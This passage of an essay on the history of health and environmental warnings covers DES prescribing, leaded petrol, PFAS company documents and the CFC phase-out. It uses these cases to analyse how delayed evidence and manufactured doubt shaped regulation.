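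EHN's *PCB pollution*, a news report on a study of remaining stocks, reports that Canada and Czechia have cut theirs by 99 per cent and the United States, which never joined the Convention, by only 3 per cent. A co-author from an American environmental group took this as a sign that the treaty works. That may well be right, but two successful members and one non-member are thin evidence, and the American stock is so poorly tracked that the 3 per cent is itself doubtful. EHN's figure of at least 26 million cubic metres of PCBs in contaminated soil and hazardous waste sites must be the volume of contaminated material, since it far exceeds all the PCBs ever made.

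### DES before the 1953 trial

The British biochemist Charles Dodds and his colleagues first made DES in 1938. It was cheap, unpatented and about five times as potent as the strongest natural oestrogen in mammals. That same year, researchers reported that it increased cancer in laboratory animals, and further reports followed in 1939 and 1941. Dodds had suggested that it might cause cancer, according to *Are the Effects of DES Over*, a medical review. By 1965 he was writing that people should be thankful it had proved "such a non-toxic substance", even though nobody had done long-term toxicity tests.

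A fall in oestrogen is a consequence of miscarriage, but doctors in the 1940s thought it was the cause. Olive and George Smith promoted DES to prevent miscarriage, based on trials with no control group. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed its use in pregnancy in 1947. A year later Bernard Laplan, a physician who believed the drug worked, cited animal experiments and warned, largely correctly, that it might have "some latent effect" on the child's reproductive system.

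### The trial and eighteen more years of prescribing

A controlled trial soon found no benefit to justify the risk. Dieckmann (1953), in *Does the Administration of Diethylstilbestrol during Pregnancy have Therapeutic Value*, gave DES to 840 patients on the Smiths' dosing schedule and compared them with women on a placebo. He found "no beneficial effect whatsoever" on the prevention of miscarriage, according to UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga*, an account from the university where he ran the trial. A smaller randomised trial reached the same conclusion.

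Dieckmann's data may even have contained evidence of harm. *Dangers of diethylstilboestrol* (Brackbill and Berendes, 1978) reanalysed his published figures and found that DES had significantly increased miscarriages, premature births and deaths of newborns. Brackbill and Berendes had reason to look for harm because they knew by then that DES had harmed the daughters of women who took it, but their statistical methods had been available in 1953.

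Doctors kept prescribing DES. *DES clinical experiment (prevention of late pregnancy complications), 1949*, a web history of the drug, recounts that Smith replied to Dieckmann's presentation of his results by saying that he and his colleagues were convinced DES had "saved many babies". Patients also wanted the drug, and two doctors who had found it ineffective wrote in 1952 that it took "a courageous physician" to refuse. One manufacturer recommended its version for all pregnancies. Ten years after the trial, the National Academy of Sciences still rated DES as "possibly effective".

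Estimates of how many women took diethylstilbestrol (DES) differ widely. Heinonen (1972), in *Diethylstilbestrol in Pregnancy*, used marketing data to estimate that 10,000 to 16,000 girls, and at most 50,000, born in the United States each year from 1960 to 1970 had mothers who took DES. The narrower range amounts to roughly 110,000 to 176,000 girls over the eleven years. The usual estimate for all American pregnancies since the 1940s is at least two million, so either doctors prescribed DES much more before 1960 or one of the estimates is badly wrong.

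### The 1971 case-control study

Between 1966 and 1969, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston treated seven young women for vaginal adenocarcinoma, a cancer the hospital had never recorded in a woman under 50. One patient's mother mentioned that she had taken DES during pregnancy and wondered whether it mattered.

Arthur Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer tested the idea with a case-control study, which compares the past exposures of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. They added an eighth case from elsewhere. According to Arizona State University's summary of the study, *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, they matched each patient with four women born in the same hospital within five days of her. They then interviewed the mothers of both groups about drugs, smoking, X-rays, bleeding and earlier miscarriages.

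| | Mother took DES | Mother did not take DES | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cases (daughters with the cancer)** | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| **Controls (daughters without it)** | 0 | 32 | 32 |

In seven of the eight matched groups, exactly one of the five women had been exposed to DES, and she was always the one with cancer. If DES had nothing to do with the disease, the chance of that would be one-fifth to the seventh power, or about 1 in 78,000. The published statistical test gave a probability below 1 in 100,000. Small studies usually fail because chance could explain their results, but this contrast was too extreme for chance to be a serious explanation.

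The cancer's rarity also helped reveal the link. It hardly ever occurred in young women who had not been exposed, so there was little background disease to hide the effect. Starting with the patients revealed the link in a sample of 40. Later estimates put the risk at about one in 1,000 exposed daughters, so researchers who started with exposed daughters would have had to follow about 8,000 of them for two decades to find eight cases.

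The finding was open to objections other than chance. Mothers of sick daughters may try harder to remember what they took, and the researchers had formed their hypothesis from some of the same patients they used to test it. Doctors also gave DES to women who had bled or miscarried before, so the troubled pregnancies, rather than the drug, might have caused the cancer. But women had long had troubled pregnancies, and this cancer had only recently appeared in young women. A second team published a case-control study with the same result within months, and the number of cases over time followed DES sales about 20 years earlier. Herbst (1972) then collected pregnancy histories from 66 patients' mothers, of whom 49 had taken DES or a related drug, nine had taken an unidentified drug and eight had taken nothing. DES was evidently the main cause, though not the only one.

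Herbst and his colleagues concluded that it was "unwise" to give DES in early pregnancy. Bhopal (2009), in *Seven mistakes and potential solutions in epidemiology*, praises them for drawing a practical conclusion instead of using the small sample or the study design as an excuse to avoid one. They had good reason to be confident, since a doctor who stopped prescribing a useless drug would lose nothing if their conclusion was wrong.

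They were also lucky that the Smiths had done their early work in Boston, which left an unusual concentration of exposed daughters there. If the patients had gone to several different hospitals, doctors might never have noticed the pattern.

### When countries stopped

In November 1971, seven months after the study appeared, the FDA declared that doctors must not use DES in pregnancy. Other countries took up to 12 years longer, according to European Environment Agency figures.

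| Country | Last year of use in pregnancy | Estimated pregnancies exposed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1971 | 2–6 million |
| United Kingdom | 1971, possibly 1973 | 7,000–8,000 |
| Norway | 1972 | no estimate |
| Netherlands | 1975 | 189,000–378,000 |
| Czechoslovakia | 1976 | 63,000 |
| Ireland | 1976 | no estimate |
| France | 1977 | 60,000–240,000 |
| Germany | 1977 | 200,000 |
| Spain | 1977, possibly 1983 | 25,000 |

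The British estimate is hard to reconcile with a European survey that placed Britain among the heaviest users. The drug stayed in use even longer outside these countries. Doctors in Brazil, Kenya and Mexico still used it in maternity care in 1985, and some in Mexico, Uganda and Poland prescribed it during pregnancy in the early 1990s.

### Effects on mothers, daughters and grandchildren

The cancer that revealed the harm done by DES was the rarest of its effects. Many more daughters have malformations of the reproductive tract than developed the cancer, and daughters also have higher risks of miscarriage, premature delivery and ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo attaches outside the womb. *Benign and Malignant Outcomes in the Offspring of Females Exposed In Utero* (Titus, Hatch and colleagues, 2024) also lists higher risks of advanced precancerous changes in the cervix and breast cancer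 at older ages in daughters, and of testicular cancer in sons. The women who took the drug had about 27 per cent more breast cancer than unexposed women, according to *Long-term cancer risk in women given diethylstilbestrol (DES) during pregnancy* (2001), which included patients from Dieckmann's trial.

Doctors have seen the vaginal cancer in exposed daughters as late as age 55. These late cases are harder to attribute to DES. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) found that this type of cancer becomes more common with age even among women born before 1947, most of whom were born too early to have been exposed.

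The evidence on cancer in the grandchildren is mostly reassuring so far. Titus and colleagues compared 964 granddaughters of women who took DES with 529 granddaughters of women who did not, and counted 18 cancers in the first group and 13 in the second. After adjustment, the rate was 17 per cent lower in the first group, but the margin of error runs from 64 per cent lower to 90 per cent higher. Most participants were also under 30 when they joined, and only about half of the mothers of eligible women passed on their daughters' contact details. In the classification of regulatory errors, the case is therefore unresolved. The evidence on other outcomes is less reassuring. *Effects of prenatal exposure to synthetic sex hormones on neurodevelopment*, a review, cites an American study of 47,450 participants that linked DES to attention deficit disorder in grandchildren, though it notes that such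 studies are still rare.

### What a restriction would have cost

The action threshold, the probability of harm at which a restriction becomes worthwhile, equals the benefit people give up divided by the size of the harm. The harm from PCBs was spread thinly over wildlife and people in many countries, and outside the mass poisonings nobody could identify individual victims. The benefit was considerable in transformers and capacitors, at least until substitutes became available in the 1970s, and much smaller in paint or copy paper, so a regulator in 1969 could reasonably have demanded more evidence to ban PCBs from transformers than to ban them from paint.

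The 1953 trial found that DES had no benefit in pregnancy, so less evidence of harm was needed to justify stopping its use there. The 1938 animal studies would have been enough, even for someone who thought they had only a small chance of applying to humans. Regulators could still have allowed the drug's other uses, including the treatment of prostate cancer. But many doctors never accepted the trial. Anyone who shared Smith's conviction that DES saved babies would have expected more babies to die if doctors stopped prescribing it, and old experiments on rodents were too weak a reason to take that risk.

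## Case histories: leaded petrol and PFAS

For about forty years, the companies that sold leaded petrol also paid for nearly all the research into its safety. The makers of PFAS, a large family of fluorinated chemicals, kept many of their findings private. Both products left lasting residues, as PCBs did. In both cases, the warning lag depended heavily on who controlled the evidence.

### The worker deaths of 1924

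In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped "knock", the premature ignition that limits an engine's power. Treating a gallon cost a penny, according to *ETHYL*, a history of the additive (Kovarik, 2005).

The first warning about leaded petrol came in October 1922, four months before it went on sale. The chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets and endanger the public. The Surgeon General, who ran the service, asked the company whether it had considered this. Thomas Midgley, who had led the search for the additive, replied that it had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's second volume, quote him as adding that the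 average street would probably be so free of lead that nobody could detect it.

In October 1924, workers making the lead additive at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five died within a week. Others had already died at a General Motors plant in Ohio and a DuPont plant in New Jersey. The total number of deaths is uncertain. Needleman and Gee count at least 11, *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman 1998) gives 13 to 15, and Kovarik counts at least 19. Midgley blamed the workers for ignoring instructions and poured a clear liquid over his hands in front of reporters to show that it was harmless. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol.

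The deaths were poor evidence about the danger to the public, because the workers had breathed concentrated vapour and motorists would use a very dilute product. The case for public danger was that lead builds up in the body from small daily doses, as doctors had known for generations, and cars were about to spread it along the streets.

The day after the fifth death at Bayway, the US Bureau of Mines published animal experiments that found no risk to the public. General Motors had paid for the experiments, and its contract allowed the Ethyl Corporation, the joint venture selling the additive, to comment on and approve drafts. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead, pointed out that the researchers had ventilated the cages well and had not let lead dust accumulate. Other critics said the Bureau had used too few animals for too short a time.

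### The 1925 conference and its committee

The Surgeon General held a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. Industry speakers argued that leaded petrol was essential to progress, that careless workers had caused the factory deaths, and that nobody had shown any harm to the public. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God".

Public health scientists wanted the companies to prove that leaded petrol was safe. Hamilton asked how anyone could control the whole country the way managers might control a factory. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* recounts that Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had warned in a speech the month before that lead poisoning would develop so insidiously that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, replied in defence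 of leaded petrol that 27 months of sales should have been enough to reveal any poisonings, which was a weak argument because lead accumulates slowly. Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to Ethyl. A week earlier he had written privately that he shared a colleague's view that lead had no business in the human body, but feared that progress could not continue under such restrictions.

Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated. In seven months they studied 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers, and found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious lead poisoning. In January 1926 they reported that there were "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that proper regulations controlled the product. They also warned that wider use or longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and asked for publicly funded research to continue.

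The estimate of public exposure was especially weak. Ethyl's own laboratory had reported that about 70 per cent of the lead stayed in the engine. According to Kovarik, one committee member used this figure to tentatively estimate the lead from traffic at 0.02 micrograms per cubic metre of air. In 1977 the air in Philadelphia contained 1.3 to 1.6 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, at least 65 times as much. Growth in traffic, which the committee had warned about, may explain much of the difference.

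The Public Health Service never did the research. It recommended a maximum amount of lead per gallon, and Ethyl agreed to it voluntarily, which removed the pressure for regulation.

The industry had a reasonable case on the benefits. Leaded petrol allowed more efficient engines at a very low price, and its exact contribution to disease was unknown. But its claim that no alternative existed was false. Kovarik found company memos discussing alcohol and benzene blends, and a US Commerce Department report printed a week before the conference noted that two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alcohol blends. Both alternatives had drawbacks. In 1921 Midgley had put the cost of alcohol from farm waste at two dollars a gallon, though Ford later quoted the committee 10 to 20 cents. Benzene causes leukaemia, so replacing lead with it would have been a risk-risk trade-off, in which a measure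 against one danger creates another.

A ban in 1926 would therefore have been defensible, but a careful regulator could have decided against it. The failure to monitor the public afterwards is much harder to excuse, since monitoring would have cost little and the committee had asked for it.

### Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist at the University of Cincinnati, had spoken first for the industry at the 1925 conference. Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont then paid for a laboratory at the university, and he directed it while serving as Ethyl's medical director. He dominated research on lead for the next forty years.

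Kehoe held that people absorb lead naturally, that the body has mechanisms for coping with it, that lead is harmless below a certain threshold, and that the public's exposure was far below that threshold. He therefore treated leaded petrol as safe until someone showed that it had caused harm, a presumption conveniently called Kehoe's rule.

Kehoe based his claim that lead was natural in the human body on two comparisons. He first tested workers at the Ohio plant who did not handle the additive, and found lead in them too. Critics objected that these men had also breathed the plant's air, so he looked for an unexposed group in a remote village outside Mexico City. The villagers also had lead in their bodies, but they cooked and ate from pottery that contained it. Both control groups were therefore contaminated, and a study that compares heavily exposed people with moderately exposed people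 will understate the effect of lead. If everyone has some lead poisoning, its symptoms can be mistaken for normal health.

Kehoe also based the threshold for harm on visible illness. Volunteers ate or breathed measured amounts of lead for months or years, and this work produced diagnostic limits of 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children. A child who had lost a few points of IQ would have counted as healthy by this standard.

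### Patterson's measurements

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead in rocks and meteorites to calculate the age of the Earth when he found that lead from the air, the water and even his own hair kept contaminating his samples. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals, which let him measure much smaller amounts of lead than Kehoe could.

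Patterson could then compare modern lead levels with those from before large-scale pollution. He and his colleagues measured lead in ancient mummies buried in sandy soil, tuna from deep water and dated layers of Greenland ice. According to Needleman, they concluded that modern people carried about 100 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors, although Needleman and Gee also give a figure of 600. In a 1965 paper, Patterson argued that scientists should call the levels Kehoe had found "typical" instead of "normal", and keep "natural" for levels that predated human pollution.

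This refuted Kehoe's main argument for safety, since finding lead in everyone showed only that everyone had been exposed. Patterson strongly suspected that typical levels caused harm, but he had not proved it, because he had measured lead and not illness. Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and recommended that the journal print it so that others could demolish it.

Kehoe and Patterson both testified to a US Senate subcommittee in 1966. Senator Edmund Muskie asked Kehoe whether he was certain that lead did no harm below the level of obvious poisoning, and Kehoe answered that he had more experience in the field than anyone else alive. Patterson told the senators that public health agencies had violated their duties by relying on the industry to help decide whether its product was dangerous. After Patterson refused research money from Ethyl, he lost contracts with the Public Health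 Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

Direct evidence of harm at ordinary levels came later. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues, who had collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 children, reported that those with more lead in their teeth had lower IQ scores. Families with more lead may also differ in other ways, and in 1988 a panel of Britain's Medical Research Council accepted a small negative association but said it could not conclude that lead at the urban levels of the time was "definitely harmful". A later analysis of seven groups of children found that a rise in blood lead from below 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of about six IQ points. The loss between 10 and 20 micrograms was smaller, so much of the damage occurred far below Kehoe's threshold.

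### The phase-out and the fall in blood lead

Catalytic converters, as well as health research, helped end the use of leaded petrol. In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit converters to new cars to meet the US Clean Air Act, and lead ruins the platinum in them. The EPA wanted a separate health rule in case someone invented a converter that worked with leaded petrol. In December 1973, 51 years after Clark's warning, it ordered refiners to reduce lead in all petrol. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) recall drafting the rule as EPA officials and stress how much they needed independent scientists.

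Ethyl and DuPont sued, arguing that nobody had been poisoned by lead in the air. They won at first, but in 1976 an appeals court upheld the rule on the explicitly precautionary ground that regulation should "precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". Kovarik writes that leaded petrol was off the American market by 1986, while Needleman and Gee date the complete phase-out to 1995.

Germany limited lead in petrol to 0.4 grams per litre in 1972 and 0.15 grams in 1976. Britain, home to Europe's largest producer of the lead additive, did not decide on the 0.15-gram limit until 1981. A 1985 European directive required every member state to sell unleaded petrol by October 1989. British campaigners wanted unleaded petrol to protect children's health, while the Germans wanted it so that cars could use catalytic converters, which would help protect their forests. Nearly all of western Europe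 had stopped using leaded petrol by 2000, and most other countries had by 2013. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, credits the World Health Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme with completing its removal from car petrol in every country.

In American national surveys, average blood lead fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, while the amount of lead going into petrol fell by half. *Lead in petrol* (1990) describes the two trends as closely correlated. The average for American children fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000.

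Manufacturers also removed lead from food-can solder and household paint in those years, so the correlation cannot isolate the effect of petrol. A European Commission study in northern Italy used lead isotopes to trace the sources of people's exposure and confirmed that petrol contributed substantially. Petrol was clearly a major cause of the high levels, even if it does not explain the whole American decline.

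### What the PFAS documents contain

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are synthetic chemicals with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom. They repel oil and water, withstand heat and break down extremely slowly. Companies have used them since the 1940s in products including non-stick pans, fabric treatments, food packaging and firefighting foam. The best studied are PFOS and PFOA. DuPont bought PFOA, which it called C8, from 3M and used it at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia.

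*The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compares 39 internal documents dated 1961 to 2006, mostly from DuPont and 3M, with the published research on PFAS.

| Period | Company documents and unpublished studies | Published research |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–1970 | Enlarged livers in rats at low doses; C8 "highly toxic when inhaled" | Illness in workers who smoked cigarettes contaminated with Teflon |
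| 1978–1981 | Raised liver enzymes in exposed workers; eye defects in two of eight babies born to workers | Fluorinated chemicals persisting in the blood of 3M workers |
| 1982–1994 | Testicular tumours in rats; a possible increase in prostate cancer at a 3M plant | Liver damage and tumours in animals; no increase in workers' deaths from liver disease |
| 2003–2011 | Increased deaths from bladder and kidney cancer, in a DuPont study filed with the EPA | Deaths of newborn rats; links to kidney and testicular cancer in people |

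The documents on pregnancy are the most troubling. DuPont moved women away from C8 and told employees in 1981 that it knew of no evidence that the chemical caused birth defects. Eight pregnancies are too few to establish a cause, but 3M had already seen eye defects in the offspring of exposed rats. DuPont had good reason to tell the women and to trace more births.

Regulators learned most of this through a lawsuit. A West Virginia farmer sued DuPont in 1998 over waste on his land, and his lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained the internal files. In 2004 the EPA accused DuPont of breaking a law that requires companies to report substantial risks. DuPont settled for $10.25 million plus $6.2 million in environmental projects, together less than 2 per cent of its annual revenue from PFOA. An independent panel, which DuPont had to fund under another settlement, reported the links to human cancer beginning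 in 2011.

The analysis has weaknesses. Bilott obtained the 39 documents to win cases against DuPont, so material that favours the company may be missing. In their abstract, Gaber and colleagues write that companies knew of the toxicity forty years before the public health community, but elsewhere they put the lead at 21 years or more. The larger figure is the gap between an early finding of toxicity in animals and the later proof of disease in people, although animal studies that found liver damage had been published by the 1980s. A finding that a chemical is highly toxic when inhaled also identifies a hazard, but is little help in estimating the risk from a frying pan or from traces in drinking water.

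The companies could also point to real uncertainty. DuPont's doctor found borderline raised liver function in 60 per cent of 31 exposed workers in 1978, but the sample was small, and a 3M-funded study in 1996 found no clinical liver disease. Still, DuPont's conduct is hard to defend. When a further comparison found raised enzymes nearly four times as often in exposed workers as in unexposed ones, the company sent the samples to two laboratories. Both sets of results followed the same trend, but the laboratories defined the normal range differently, and DuPont adopted the more permissive definition.

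### How manufactured doubt works

Manufactured doubt is the practice of keeping a hazard looking unproven to delay regulation. It depends on who funds the research, who holds the data and what standard of proof regulators demand.

Whoever funds research can choose which questions scientists ask. Kehoe's sponsors paid for studies of visible poisoning in adults, and almost nobody paid for studies of children's intelligence until federal money became available in the 1970s. Kehoe may well have believed everything he said, but because of how research was funded, few others could contradict him.

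Gaber and colleagues found that the PFAS makers mostly suppressed unfavourable results, and they describe this "production of silence" as more important in this case than the manufacture of doubt. They found no evidence in the files that companies had commissioned favourable studies, though the archive is too small to rule it out. *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* cites other industry documents that describe a strategy to "command the science" on PFAS.

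If a regulator acts only on proof of harm, a study that nobody runs delays action as much as a study that finds nothing. In the 1980s the British government asked its experts whether the evidence proved that lead was doing children obvious harm. If it had asked them for the lowest exposure at which any effect was detectable, their answer would have been very different.

Industry funding alone does not show that doubt is manufactured. Regulators require drug and pesticide companies to pay for safety tests, and publicly funded scientists were also cautious about lead. A better test is whether a company allows research that could prove it wrong and publishes the results. Ethyl and DuPont did badly on that test, but critics who infer bad faith from every expression of uncertainty would also condemn honest scientists.

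### Limits on PFAS and the European proposal

Once researchers had more data, American estimates of a safe level fell sharply. In 2016 the EPA advised that drinking water should contain no more than 70 parts per trillion of PFOA and PFOS. In 2022 it cut the interim advisory levels to 0.004 parts per trillion for PFOA and 0.020 for PFOS, a 17,500-fold reduction for PFOA. Neither advisory was binding, and in 2023 the EPA proposed enforceable limits for six PFAS. Regulators have also disagreed about the same evidence. New Jersey based its PFOS limit on damage to the immune system, while the EPA judged in 2016 that the data on that effect were too incomplete to use.

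In January 2023, authorities in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed a European restriction on more than 10,000 PFAS as a group. Mondaq's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026) explains that they wanted to stop companies from replacing a restricted chemical with an untested close relative. But a group ban may also cover harmless substances. The European Chemicals Agency's risk committee supported a restriction in March 2026 and estimated that a comprehensive one could cut emissions by about 96 per cent over 30 years. Mondaq's *RAC And Draft SEAC Opinions Support REACH PFAS Restriction With Targeted Derogations* (2026) reports that the committee acknowledged limited evidence that fluoropolymers, the plastics that include Teflon, are mobile, accumulate in living things or are toxic. The committee was also concerned about the other PFAS that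 escape when companies make or dispose of these plastics.

The Agency's socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026. It supported a group ban with exemptions for uses where a ban would do society more harm than good, as Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026) reports. In its draft opinion, the committee had judged a full, immediate ban likely to be disproportionate, partly because some uses have no good substitute. PFAS are much harder to replace in some medical devices and electronics than in ski wax or cosmetics. The committee had not assessed eight sectors in detail, including printing and military equipment, and recommended exempting them until they are assessed. The European Commission now has to draft the restriction, and member states will vote on it.

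## Case histories: the ozone layer and other warnings that were heeded

Like PFAS, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic fluorinated chemicals that manufacturers valued for their stability, but governments responded much faster to the warning about CFCs. American regulators banned most CFC aerosols four years after two chemists suggested that the gases might destroy ozone and seven years before anyone reported a hole in the ozone layer.

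### The warning of 1974

Refrigerator makers adopted CFCs around 1930 because, unlike the ammonia and sulphur dioxide they replaced, CFCs were neither flammable nor poisonous. Other companies later used them in aerosol cans and foams and as solvents. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found CFCs in the air over the remote Atlantic, but he saw no conceivable hazard in such tiny amounts.

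Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know what eventually happened to the gases. They published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974:

1. CFCs barely react with anything in the lower atmosphere and do not dissolve in rain, so they last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere, which contains most of the ozone.
2. Strong ultraviolet light there breaks the molecules apart and frees chlorine atoms.
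3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide then meets a loose oxygen atom, which frees the chlorine again: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom comes out of the fourth step unchanged and can start again at the third. By the usual estimate, one atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it forms a more stable compound. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts, so losing ozone would expose people to more of that light. CFCs already in the air would keep destroying ozone for decades after production stopped so, as with PCBs, waiting for visible damage meant accepting much more damage.

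### Restrictions before anyone had observed harm

DuPont, the largest producer, replied that the theory was unproven and that nobody had detected any loss of ozone. It promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. Some critics argued that volcanoes release far more chlorine than CFCs do, though rain washes most of that out before it reaches the stratosphere.

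The science was uncertain. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 7 per cent in 1976, about 16 per cent in 1979 and only 2 to 4 per cent in 1984, as chemists revised their measurements of the reactions. A regulator who waited for better science would have been less worried in 1984 than in 1976.

In 1978, American regulators banned CFCs as propellants in all but essential aerosols. Sprays had accounted for about half of American CFC use, and most could work with hydrocarbons or a hand pump instead. The switch carried some risk because hydrocarbons are flammable, but consumers gave up very little. They had already begun to avoid CFC sprays before the ban. Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar bans. The bans did not affect refrigeration, foams or solvents, and growth in those uses pushed world production back up in the 1980s.

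The Vienna Convention of March 1985 provided a framework for cooperation on ozone research, observation and scientific assessment (Down To Earth, *World Ozone Day*, 2025), but it set no limits on CFCs. The United States and its allies had wanted other countries to ban aerosols, as they had already done, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which it already had.

### The Antarctic hole and the Montreal Protocol

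Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third. Molina and Rowland had identified the right chemicals in 1974, but they had expected a slow thinning, mostly at much higher altitudes, and had not known about the effect of polar clouds. NOAA (2026), the American government's ocean and atmosphere agency, explains that a ring of wind around Antarctica, the polar vortex, holds air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere, and that interacting with the cloud particles enables chlorine and bromine to destroy ozone.

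Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, when scientists still disagreed about the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. Researchers flying from Chile that month found that ozone was low where chlorine monoxide was high, but they announced their results only after the signing. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later described the treaty as a preventive measure and recalled that delegates had deliberately set the hole aside. Even if they kept it out of the formal talks, it very likely influenced the ministers who had to approve the treaty.

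| Date | Measure | Evidence of harm at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | The United States bans most CFC aerosols | No detected loss of ozone |
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention, with no limits on CFCs | No published evidence of a hole |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol, to halve CFC production and use by 1998 | A large seasonal hole with a disputed cause |
| 1990 | London amendment, to end CFC production by 2000 | Strong evidence that CFCs caused the hole, and thinner ozone over northern countries |
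| 1992 | Copenhagen revision, to end it in richer countries by 1996 | The same, with further losses |

In David Gee's terms, the aerosol ban was precaution, the phase-outs of the 1990s were prevention, and the 1987 treaty was somewhere between the two. The European Environment Agency includes CFCs among its late lessons, and in 2001 its director expected some thousands of extra skin cancers over the next 50 years. The United States acted on aerosols four years after the warning, but binding international limits took effect only in 1989, 15 years after it. People on both sides of the argument about precaution can therefore cite the case in their favor.

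### The "world avoided" studies

Atmospheric scientists have tried to estimate what the treaty prevented by simulating a world without it. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues assumed that ozone-depleting substances would have grown by 3 per cent a year. Their simulated world had lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

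Van Dijk and colleagues (2013), in *Skin Cancer Risks Avoided by the Montreal Protocol*, combined simulations of this kind with a model of how skin cancer increases with ultraviolet exposure. They estimated that by 2030 the treaty would be preventing about two million cases a year worldwide, or 14 per cent of the cases that would otherwise occur. The EPA's much larger figure of 443 million cases covers all Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

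Growth of 3 per cent a year doubles emissions about every 23 years, and in the simulations nobody intervenes even as ozone collapses over populated countries. Real governments would almost certainly have acted at some point. The figures for the 2060s therefore estimate the benefit of regulating CFCs at all, which is much larger than the benefit of regulating them in 1987 instead of, say, 1997. Estimates for earlier years are more reliable because they depend less on assumed growth. Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) calculated that without the treaty the Antarctic hole would have been 40 per cent larger by 2013.

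### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Governments have banned nearly 99 per cent of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius* (Braun, 2023). The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment every four years. The latest full assessment, from 2022, projected that if current policies continue, ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026). WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their levels before the ozone hole.

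The ozone hole in any single year is a poor guide to recovery. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while NOAA ranked the 2026 hole as the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The 2026 hole was larger because an unusually strong polar vortex kept a larger area cold, not because chlorine levels had jumped. Newman estimated that the hole, which peaked at 10.5 million square miles, would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. It was also shallower than some earlier holes. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) gives its lowest reading over the South Pole as 105 Dobson units, the standard measure of the ozone overhead, compared with a record low of 92 in 2006.

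The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent of them would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) identifies this exemption as a cause of delay. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that emissions of these chemicals, together with debris from spacecraft, could put off recovery by up to a decade.

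### Why governments acted on CFCs

The small number of companies that made CFCs is a common but incomplete explanation for the treaty's success. DuPont alone accounted for about a quarter of world output, so a few firms could deliver most of the cuts. But few companies made the lead additive for petrol either, and it stayed on sale for decades.

The availability of substitutes explains more. Sprays had substitutes in 1978, so regulators started with sprays, as they had started with the open uses of PCBs. Substitutes for the refrigerants in refrigerators were harder to find. DuPont shelved its search around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation looked likely again. The prospect of limits therefore helped produce the substitutes that made the limits affordable. Some of these substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons, are powerful greenhouse gases,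 and in 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to phase them down. Braun reports an estimate that the Kigali amendment should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

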